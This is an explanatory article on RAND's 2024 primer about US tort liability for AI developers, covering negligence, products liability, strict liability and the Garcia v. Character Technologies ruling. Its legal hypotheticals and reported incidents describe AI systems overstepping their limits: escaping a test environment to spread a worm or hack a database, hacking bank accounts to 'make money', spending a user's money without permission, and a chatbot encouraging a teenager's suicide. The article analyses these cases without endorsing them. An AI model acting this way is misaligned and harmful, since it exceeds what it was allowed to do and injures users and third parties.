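# RAND's 2024 report on US tort liability for large-scale AI damages

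## What does the RAND report ask, and what is tort law?

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* is a 65-page report from 2024 about when American courts could make an AI developer pay for mass harm. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. A developer here is a company that trains an AI model and stores, uses or releases it. The harm may come from the model's own behavior or from someone using the model to do damage.

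Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, wrote the report with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, a nonprofit American research institute. They call it a primer and wrote it for developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training. They describe the basic features of current US tort law, then work out what those features mean for a company whose model has caused large-scale harm.

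Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that developers already face considerable liability under existing law, especially those that skip rigorous safety procedures. Much remains uncertain about how courts will apply the law to AI. They say precautions make harm less likely and also make a court less likely to hold the company responsible if harm occurs anyway.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published in May 2024 by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, describes three hypothetical cases that could lead to a lawsuit against an AI developer. In the first, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a company releases a system without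 checking how criminals could misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards, and within months someone uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The three writers thought it plausible that the developer would be liable in all three cases under the law at the time. They also conceded that courts had decided few if any cases about companies that build general-purpose models, so there was little evidence for a stronger conclusion.

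### Law that judges make

None of those cases depends on a statute about AI. Tort law is common law, which means judges make most of it as they decide disputes. When a new kind of accident comes to court, a judge looks at how courts handled older kinds and can extend or narrow those rules without waiting for a legislature to act.

Under tort law's most important rule, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey stress that this duty binds AI developers by default, and would do so even if lawmakers never passed a rule on AI liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company owes the duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers. A contract can sometimes limit what a company owes its own customers, but a hospital whose computers are shut down by a stray worm may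 never have signed one. Protection is strongest against bodily injury and property damage. Duties not to cause emotional or reputational injury are narrower, and tort law hardly covers some harms that people worry about, such as election interference.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan describes tort law as perhaps the oldest legal regime that bears on AI. It applies to a new technology automatically, before anyone has written a statute for it. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law will be the main way of governing AI for now, because there is still little regulation of model development that applies before harm occurs.

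Legislatures can change any of this. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* points out that they can define what care a developer owes or create a new standard of liability. They can also replace the judges' rules altogether for a given industry. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments set up a special system of liability and compulsory insurance for civilian reactors. AI has no system that comprehensive. By 2026, though, state and federal lawmakers had begun to pass statutes that alter the liability of AI developers. Ramakrishnan observes that these mostly address harms like suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. Courts had also begun to hear the first large batch of suits over AI models.

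### Fifty bodies of law

The United States has fifty bodies of state tort law, each developed by that state's courts, and a smaller body of federal tort law. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a personal injury suit, the Supreme Court ruled that there is no general federal common law, so a federal judge who hears an ordinary tort dispute between citizens of different states must apply a state's tort law.

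The states agree on much of tort law, including the general duty of care, but their differences can decide a case. They disagree about how strict the special rules for defective products should be, and about whether a gun manufacturer should pay when someone commits a crime with its gun. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey would not be surprised by a similar split over the misuse of AI models.

Courts decide which state's law governs a suit by applying choice-of-law rules, which also vary from state to state. A minority of states follow the older approach and apply the law of the place where the injury happened. Most now weigh several connections, such as where the injury occurred, where the defendant acted and where the parties live. If the worm that escaped from the test environment ruined machines in Texas, Ohio and New York, and the developer was in California, each owner's claim would fall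 under the law of the owner's own state under the older approach. A court using the newer approach might apply California law to all of the claims. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, is rewriting its guide to choice of law. Its members approved a sixth draft in May 2026, including chapters on contracts and business organizations, according to its *ALI Reporter* (2026).

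So one accident could produce many suits in many states under different rules, and Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey treat this as a serious part of a developer's risk. A panel of federal judges can reduce duplicated effort by sending similar federal suits to a single court for the stages before trial, but that court must still apply to each suit the state law that governs it. A worm can also spread abroad, so foreign owners might sue under foreign law. A cautious developer therefore has reason to plan for the strictest state whose law might plausibly apply, since a good record under its home state's law could give it little protection elsewhere.

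### What a court can order, and who decides

The usual remedy in tort is money. Compensatory damages aim to cover the victim's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages, ruined property, and pain and suffering. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter, typically for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, so these matter most to a developer that knew of a grave danger and went ahead anyway. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

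Of these remedies, only an injunction can be ordered before anyone is hurt. A judge could in principle forbid a dangerous release, but someone outside the company would first have to learn of the danger and persuade the judge that it was real. That would be difficult because most of the relevant knowledge is inside the company. Damages come after the harm and influence a developer beforehand only to the extent that it expects to pay them.

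The law of tort remedies is still changing. In May 2026 the American Law Institute approved its first separate volume on the subject, which covers, among other things, courts' disagreement over the standard for punitive damages. Hawaii's Supreme Court has already adopted the volume's approach to that standard, but other states may not. Both the chance of losing and the size of a possible award therefore still depend partly on which state's law applies.

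In a tort case, the judge settles questions of law, such as whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty, and decides whether the case may go forward. If it does, a jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. The injured person must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means a likelihood above 50 percent, according to an article in Lawfare. This standard is much lower than the one prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial.

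"Reasonable care" is a deliberately loose standard because it has to cover everything from icy sidewalks to chemical plants. The looseness is a bigger problem with AI, where two juries could look at the same safety tests and reach opposite verdicts. Courts can rely on industry standards and expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that many of the leading technical researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies a victim would be suing.

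Most claims never reach a jury. Litigation is slow and expensive, and verdicts are hard to predict, so a developer or its insurer will often prefer to settle by paying a known sum now. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey count settlements as part of a developer's exposure because even a claim that might fail at trial can cost a significant amount if it is plausible enough to get there.

Settlements can also prolong uncertainty about the law, because judges make tort law by deciding cases, and they don't decide cases that settle. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the vast majority of viable claims settle, and that those that don't can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. AI models, by contrast, change within months. It is quite possible, then, that developers will pay large sums over AI accidents while the rules stay nearly as unclear as they were in 2024.

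### The doctrines the report covers

An injured person can usually sue on several legal theories at once, and the report covers four. Negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, gets about twelve pages, roughly four of them on harm that other people do with a developer's model. Products liability, the special rules for harm from defective products, gets nine. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities gets three. Under this theory, people who carry out an activity such as blasting must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. Public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, gets two. Another four pages cover possible defenses against liability: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for content supplied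 by others.

The report's emphasis on negligence makes sense for a primer, because the duty of care already covers everyone. Under the other theories, a court must first accept, for example, that an AI model is a "product" or that training one belongs in the same class as storing explosives.

Still, many specialists would dispute this choice. By Ramakrishnan's own account, legal scholars writing on AI liability have been largely hostile to negligence and have preferred other doctrines as the main or only basis for governing AI. Much of their work predates today's general-purpose models and deals with narrower systems, such as those in self-driving cars and medical devices. In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defense of negligence against these critics, arguing that a flexible rule suits a technology with so many uses.

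### Related work at RAND and the American Law Institute

RAND published another report on the subject that year, *Liability for harms from AI systems* (2024), which Smith also co-wrote. On October 24, 2024, two other parts of RAND, its Institute for Civil Justice and its Feinberg Center for Catastrophic Risk Management and Compensation, held a two-hour panel on tort liability and AI. RAND's written summary of the panel, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists six tools that participants proposed, including courts, rules for particular sectors, and safe harbors, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts the broader question of which legal and policy measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

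The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI has the best chance of influencing judges. The Institute is best known for its Restatements, systematic accounts of existing law that it addresses mainly to courts. When its Council approved the AI project in October 2024, the project's leader, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, explained in the Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that there was not yet enough case law to restate. The group is therefore drafting "Principles", which the Institute addresses mainly to legislatures, agencies and private bodies, but also to courts where established law is scarce. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, and leaves copyright, defamation and privacy to others.

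Ramakrishnan is helping to write it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ketan Ramakrishnan*, a profile page at Harvard, gives the role as associate reporter. Reporters are the scholars who draft an Institute text. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists both Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld under "Reporters". The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names the other participants, who include James M. Anderson of RAND, judges, law professors, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

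The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is at an early stage. The Institute scheduled an advisers' meeting on a draft for June 26, 2026, and another, on a Preliminary Draft, for October 30. Members did not vote on any of the text at their annual meeting in May 2026, so a court could not yet cite it as the Institute's position. If the finished Principles end up close to the RAND report, that will be weaker confirmation of the report than it might seem, because Ramakrishnan will have worked on both.

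## When would a developer be liable for negligence?

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was both the factual and the proximate cause of the harm, and that there was an injury. Much of the argument over AI is about foreseeability. Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that American courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause.

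### Duty and breach

A developer owes the general duty of care when it trains a model, tests it, stores its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and releases it. Ramakrishnan sees this breadth as an advantage of negligence over rules written for products on sale, since a model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, or after someone steals it. Judges can still decline to recognize a duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. These limits could particularly hurt victims of a mass AI accident.

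Breach means conduct that falls short of reasonable care. The risk taken must be unreasonable, as Fathom, an AI policy group, explains in its newsletter. Jurors consider how likely harm was, how bad it could have been and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand combined these factors into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability.

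In a hypothetical example, a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.2%. That reduction is worth $30 million in expectation (0.003 × $10 billion), $10 million more than the safeguard costs, so omitting it looks negligent. If the safeguard cut the chance only to 0.4%, the expected saving would be $10 million, less than its cost, and omitting it would look reasonable. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, so at a real trial the two sides' experts would probably disagree about how much the safeguard reduces the risk. The burden also includes lost benefits to users, such as when a safeguard makes a model refuse legitimate requests. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence takes such losses into account better than stricter rules do.

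Jurors are supposed to judge the developer by what it knew or should have known at the time, whatever happened afterwards. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, though the damages are very different. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases an untested model has been careless even if no one is injured, though no one could then sue for negligence.

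Most jurors have little idea what a careful AI company does, so they rely heavily on evidence of what other AI companies do. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey write that if many companies in an industry take a precaution, courts will typically see this as strong evidence that skipping it is negligent. Their examples include testing models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring them for dangerous use and protecting the weights from theft. A developer can replace a common practice with something comparably rigorous. If it skips the practice without a substitute, it must explain to a jury why it rejected a step that its competitors knew about and could afford.

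Ignoring industry custom hurts a developer's defense more than following it helps. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case about a shattered shower door, New York's highest court allowed evidence that landlords customarily used safer glass, but held that the jury still had to decide whether the custom was reasonable. A whole industry can be careless, and Abungu argues that the near-universal use of opaque AI models does not prove that using them is reasonable. Similarly, Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that breaking a safety statute is powerful evidence of negligence, while obeying it usually doesn't rule out liability. Custom may also be unstable in an industry with few leading companies. If two of them drop a test to release models sooner, it becomes harder to say that most companies run it.

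### Factual and proximate cause

A breach is the factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The question is what would have happened if the developer had taken care, and a careful developer might still have released the model. A company that skipped a safety test can therefore defend itself by arguing that the test would have found nothing.

Proximate cause limits how far liability extends. According to Abungu, courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unexpected, or the victim was outside the group of people at risk. The table applies these elements to the four stages of a developer's work, which all carry the same duty of care.

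| Stage | Possible breach | Factual cause | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewarding success at long tasks without checking whether the model learns to deceive | Would a check have revealed the problem? | Was this kind of harm a foreseeable result of deception? |
| Testing | Running a hacking test with weak containment | Would stronger containment have held? | Damage to strangers' computers is an obvious risk |
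| Storing | Leaving weights exposed to hackers or disloyal staff | Would better security have stopped this thief, possibly a foreign state? | Was the thief's later crime foreseeable? |
| Releasing | Skipping misuse tests or safeguards | Could the attacker have done the same with another model? | Was the user's crime, or the model's own misbehavior, foreseeable? |

### Three hypothetical cases

Van der Merwe and colleagues call their three cases careless development, autonomous misbehavior and intentional misuse. Careless development is the easiest case for an injured person to win. In it, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm gets out. No outsider's decision comes between the company and the damage, and the company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because its researchers were testing for the very ability that caused it. The main dispute would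 be over whether the company breached its duty of care. A company that overlooked a known weakness in its containment would be in a much worse position than one whose containment failed because of a flaw that no expert had noticed.

In a broadly similar incident in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. It is unclear whether any legal claim followed. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* said the question of who should pay when models go wrong remained unanswered after the incident.

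In the autonomous misbehavior case, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The developer would say that it never predicted this, but the legal question is whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen it. Evidence that a reasonable developer would have done so has grown since 2024. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which companies described models taking "reckless excessive measures" to complete difficult tasks. Ramakrishnan also cites a journalist's account of an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without being told to buy them. This was far less serious than bank fraud, but it shows an agent spending a user's money without permission. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to describe the exact chain of events. The description the court accepts may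 well decide the case.

In the intentional misuse case, the company's failure to check for misuse or add reasonable safeguards nearly proves breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues also specify that the criminal could not have built or used the worm without the model, or if such safeguards had been in place, which establishes factual cause. The remaining question is whether the company should have to pay for someone else's crime.

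### When someone else does the damage

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey report that in most American courts today, a developer that carelessly enables another person to do harm can be liable if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. If it wasn't, the other person's act is an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. In practice, some courts require the misuse to have been readily or especially foreseeable, and others may refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse.

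Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey see arguments both for and against treating harm from AI as foreseeable. Experts publicly debate the misuse of advanced AI, and several leading developers take significant precautions against it. A company would struggle to persuade a jury that it could not have foreseen misuse that its competitors were spending money to prevent. But many of the risks were new and had not yet led to harm when the RAND report came out, so a developer could argue that warnings of possible harm are not the same as a record of accidents.

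Because safeguards count as evidence that harm was foreseeable, a developer's own precautions could help the person suing it. But a developer with strong safeguards can still argue that it took reasonable care. The evidence is most damaging to a company that knew what other developers were doing and did much less.

The RAND report's comparison with guns helps explain how states might disagree about developers' liability. Some courts have protected gun makers even where criminal misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues say this was partly because those courts thought liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. If states split over AI in the same way, a careless developer whose model enables a nationwide attack might be held liable in some states but not in others.

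The comparison with guns is imperfect. A 2005 federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, which limits how far state judges can shape the law in that area. Gun makers also lose control of a gun when they sell it. A developer that keeps its weights private and offers access over the internet can watch for suspicious requests and suspend accounts, as Ramakrishnan points out, so it resembles the owner of a shooting range more than a gun maker. A developer that publishes its weights is closer to a gun maker, because it can no longer monitor use and others can easily remove the safeguards. Its best chance to take care comes before release, so a court would probably focus on the decision to release.

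By 2026, the argument that harm from AI is too novel to foresee looked weaker for cyberattacks. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to try to compromise American government systems. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 news report that a hacker had used Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. Courts generally require that the kind of harm be foreseeable, but not its details. It is therefore a fairly strong inference, though not settled law, that such attacks would make later ones easier to foresee.

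Jurors should judge a release by what was foreseeable at the time, so an attack in 2026 does little to show that misuse of a model released in 2024 was foreseeable. A data theft also doesn't make a biological attack foreseeable. Ramakrishnan knows of no successful AI-enabled bioterrorism on the public record. But OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A developer with such a finding would have trouble arguing that this misuse was unforeseeable, even if it had never happened before. A judge could still refuse on policy grounds to impose liability for a foreseeable attack, as judges did in gun cases.

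### Abungu's proposal

Abungu proposes making it harder for judges to dismiss cases for lack of foreseeability. The proposal covers suits against developers over personal injuries caused by AI agents that act with little or no human supervision. It focuses on duty, which a judge decides, because a claim that fails on duty never reaches a jury.

States differ in how they decide whether a duty exists. Some, such as Oregon, effectively presume one, and Abungu would leave their law unchanged. Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption but let judges set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would allow that only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case before they recognize a duty. Abungu wants courts like these to treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment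 or malfunction of a developer's agent. Misalignment here means behavior that conflicts with what people intended.

In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. At present, a developer in a state like New York could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular error, and might win before trial. Under the proposal, the family's claim would survive that stage. The developer could still persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the death was too remote from anything it did.

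Abungu justifies the change by arguing that developers put performance ahead of simplicity and transparency, and so chose to build systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. This argument is less convincing for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. No transparent method offers abilities comparable to those of general-purpose models, so developers could only choose whether to build such models at all. But one can support the proposal without believing that opacity is a kind of fault, since its main effect is to let juries decide more cases. A bigger limitation is its scope, which would exclude the victims in all three of van der Merwe and colleagues' cases because their losses were damaged property or stolen money.

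### Proof, juries and settlement

Victims may find it hardest to prove what caused their loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI and who never learns that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even a victim who identifies the model may have to distinguish the developer's role from those of the user and any company that modified the model.

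Courts sometimes ease this burden when the defendant's carelessness is the reason evidence is missing. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure to provide one had not caused the deaths. A victim might make a similar argument against a developer that unreasonably failed to keep records of how people used its model.

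If the case goes to trial, jurors will bring their own intuitions about who caused the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested these intuitions in five online studies with British and American participants. In the study most relevant to developers, 159 people each read one of two stories about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user, the AI and the developer had each caused the losses.

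In the misuse story, the user ordered the hack. The developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave the user an average causal score of 85.7, the developer 77.9 and the AI 54.3. The difference between the user and the developer was not statistically significant. In the other story, the user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and went grocery shopping, and the developer had not done enough safety testing. The developer averaged 81.8, the AI 73.3 and the user 38.1. The difference between the developer and the AI was not statistically significant.

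Participants still blamed the developer when the user was a criminal, which somewhat weakens the position of developers that hope to blame the user. But the developer behaved badly in both stories, and Carro and Lagnado did not test how people would judge a careful one. Their participants also answered alone, without a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors. Participants thought the hack was more foreseeable for the developer that had tested its system and ignored the result (80.8) than for the one that had tested too little (61.7), although they blamed the two about equally.

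Few developers will want a jury to decide a negligence claim against them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025. A settlement with Character.AI and Google was reported in January 2026, along with settlements in four related cases. The ruling shows that a negligence claim against a chatbot company can survive a motion to dismiss, but no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

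### Two gaps in negligence law

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but has two reservations. The first concerns people who lose money or suffer emotionally without any bodily injury or property damage. Suppose a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, or its chatbot foreseeably engages a child in sexualized conversation and causes severe distress. A human who did these things could be liable for an intentional wrong. But an AI model is not a legal person and cannot be sued, and the developer usually has no duty to take care against purely economic or emotional harm. The victim may have no claim against anyone, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem".

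Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care so that developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Courts could also base the duty on clear expectations about how a safe model behaves. Either way, the victim would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

The second reservation is that carelessness is expensive to prove. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, or one that agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which he kills her. The families could probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But they would have to search the developer's records and hire experts, and the cost and uncertainty would reduce what they could expect from a settlement and might keep some of them from suing.

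Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", modeled partly on a similar rule in products liability. A person who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests, such as whether the behavior would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violates society's clear expectations of safety, or whether it goes against the developer's specific intentions. The last test would be convenient for courts to apply where a developer has published detailed rules for its models, but it could also give developers a reason to publish vaguer rules.

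The two remedies might work together in the case of the model that hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. If a court treated the stolen money as a purely economic loss, the account holders might have no negligence claim under existing law. The wider duty would give them a claim, and the malfunction doctrine would let it reach a jury because hacking a bank is plainly a crime when a person does it.

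## Could a developer be liable despite taking care, or be shielded from suit?

A developer that took every reasonable precaution should win a negligence case, but it could still face claims that do not depend on carelessness. The most developed of these is products liability, which makes a company that sells or distributes a defective product pay for the injuries and property damage the defect causes. Some of its rules are strict, meaning they apply regardless of the care taken, while others are close to negligence. The RAND report's chapter on products liability opens with the question of whether AI systems are products.

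### Is software a product?

Judges developed products liability for physical goods. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Software is hard to classify under this definition. A program that a customer buys once and installs is much like a toaster, but a company that runs a program on its own computers and changes it every few weeks looks more like a service provider, and services ordinarily fall under negligence alone. Courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including those in video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

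Recent decisions differ on whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed product claims over certain features of social media platforms, while a California state judge held that such platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly resolved whether software in general is a product.

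### Four ways to prove a defect

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent that maintains their computer networks. While installing a routine update at forty hospitals, the agent shuts down bedside monitors, and patients die because nobody notices they are in trouble. If a court treated the agent as a product, the families probably couldn't claim a manufacturing defect (a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle), because every copy of the agent is the same. They would have to argue that its design or warnings were defective.

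Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. The families might propose an agent that asks a person before turning off any device. The company could answer that constant requests for approval would delay urgent security repairs. This test is close to negligence, but the burden of proof can differ. Under California's standard jury instruction, once the families show that the design was a substantial factor in the deaths, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states make the injured person prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

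This test is awkward to apply when nobody chose the behavior that caused the damage. Ramakrishnan explains that developers don't design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, because training finds them through automated trial and error. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, is clearly a design choice. But if the prompt was fine and the agent had a hidden tendency to shut down unfamiliar devices, the families' real complaint is that the company tested too little.

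Some states use the simpler consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, however careful its maker was. No hospital expects maintenance software to turn off monitors, so the families would have a strong claim. Ramakrishnan calls this arguably the only genuinely strict test for defective design.

The consumer expectations test can work badly for people who are not the product's customers. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a company whose fertilizer was allegedly used in the Oklahoma City bomb, in part because the victims couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer could make a similar argument if a terrorist misused its model, since the model would have worked as its ordinary users expected.

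The malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind usually result from a defect and other causes are unlikely. The families wouldn't have to find the flaw in the agent's weights, which even experts might be unable to do. They would still have to address other explanations, such as a hospital employee giving the agent the wrong list of devices, but that would be hard to believe given the same failure at forty hospitals.

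A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a foreseeable risk. If tests had shown that the agent sometimes stops devices it doesn't recognize, the company should have told the hospitals. The families would also have to show that a warning would have prevented the deaths, although some courts presume that people would have heeded an adequate one. Liability for poor warnings does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal will ignore the warning.

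### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of these rules for a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. The defendants asked for dismissal before either side had proved anything, so Judge Anne Conway had to accept Megan Garcia's allegations as true in her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

In April 2023, Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team, and a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the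 phone and asked the chatbot what it would think if he came home to it right then. The chatbot urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

The defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway ruled that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The characters' statements about sex and suicide were content. The alleged design defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving users no way to exclude indecent material, and making the characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

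That reasoning could apply very broadly, since almost any harmful sentence from a model depends on some design choice. A stricter judge could treat most of the same output as expression. The distinction would matter most in a mass-harm case where the model contributed words, such as instructions for making a pathogen. If an agent hacked a bank or switched off monitors, its developer would have trouble describing those actions as expression.

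Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. Garcia alleged that Google's own research had revealed the dangers of the underlying technology, and that Google still supplied specialized computing power that the app needed to run. This part of the ruling is relevant to other companies that supply computing power to AI developers. Garcia's claim for failure to warn also survived. It was enough for her to allege that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the danger, and she did not have to show a history of heeding warnings.

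Law360's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows that the January 2026 settlement also covered injuries to other underage users, including a second suicide. Because the case settled, an appeals court will probably never review Conway's ruling. Other judges can find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope about how their cases will end.

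### What products liability would miss

Products liability generally applies only after a commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan objects that it would not cover the thefts and internal accidents that negligence does. Products liability would not apply even if spies intercepted a model's weights on their way to a government laboratory for safety testing.

A court might treat publishing a model's weights for free as commercial if the company did it to promote another part of its business, but probably not otherwise. Judges could extend product liability rules to every free release, but because everyone in a product's chain of distribution is normally liable for its defects, a hobbyist who put a free model into a small public app could then be liable alongside the company that trained it.

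Ramakrishnan also worries that jurors would focus on the finished product and overlook the developer's conduct. For example, a developer's employees might ignore alerts that a customer is using a model for a cyberattack. The model's design may be good even though the monitoring was careless. In many states the victim could also sue for negligence, but the same jury would hear both claims and might decide both based on the design.

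Catherine Sharkey of New York University, probably the most prominent supporter of the products approach, thinks it can take a developer's conduct into account, since choices about training data and testing could support a products claim. In an article for Lawfare, Sharkey also favors the approach because it would combine close monitoring before a model reaches the market with lawsuits after harm occurs.

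American law already has that combination for many medical devices, a subject of Sharkey's earlier work, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews them before sale. General-purpose models have no equivalent regulator, so if a court called them products, their developers would face lawsuits without any such review. The two scholars still disagree less than they first appear to, since Ramakrishnan is open to some strict products liability for AI but denies that it could replace negligence. The examples of theft and internal use support that denial convincingly.

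### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities doesn't require a sale, so it could in principle cover harm from stolen weights and escaped models. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry this kind of liability.

The Institute's 1977 Restatement gives courts six factors to weigh:

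- how likely harm is
- how severe it would be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

Under the 2010 version, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

A court could reach either answer for AI. Enormous numbers of people use chatbots, but few companies train the most capable models, so the answer depends largely on which of these a judge treats as the activity. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many developers, which would make developing such models harder to call uncommon. The developer could also argue that negligence law is enough because better containment or security would have prevented the accident. That argument succeeded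 in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), where a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a company that had shipped a toxic, flammable chemical by rail through the Chicago area.

Courts are especially reluctant to impose this form of strict liability once a dangerous item has left its maker's control. A company that sets off dynamite is strictly liable, but the company that sold it generally isn't. In a 1985 case against a gun maker, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than come from improper use. A developer that publishes its model's weights would rely on such cases, but one that tests a dangerous model on its own computers could not, because it is carrying out the activity itself. This form of strict liability therefore fits harm from a worm that escapes from a test better than harm from a user's crime.

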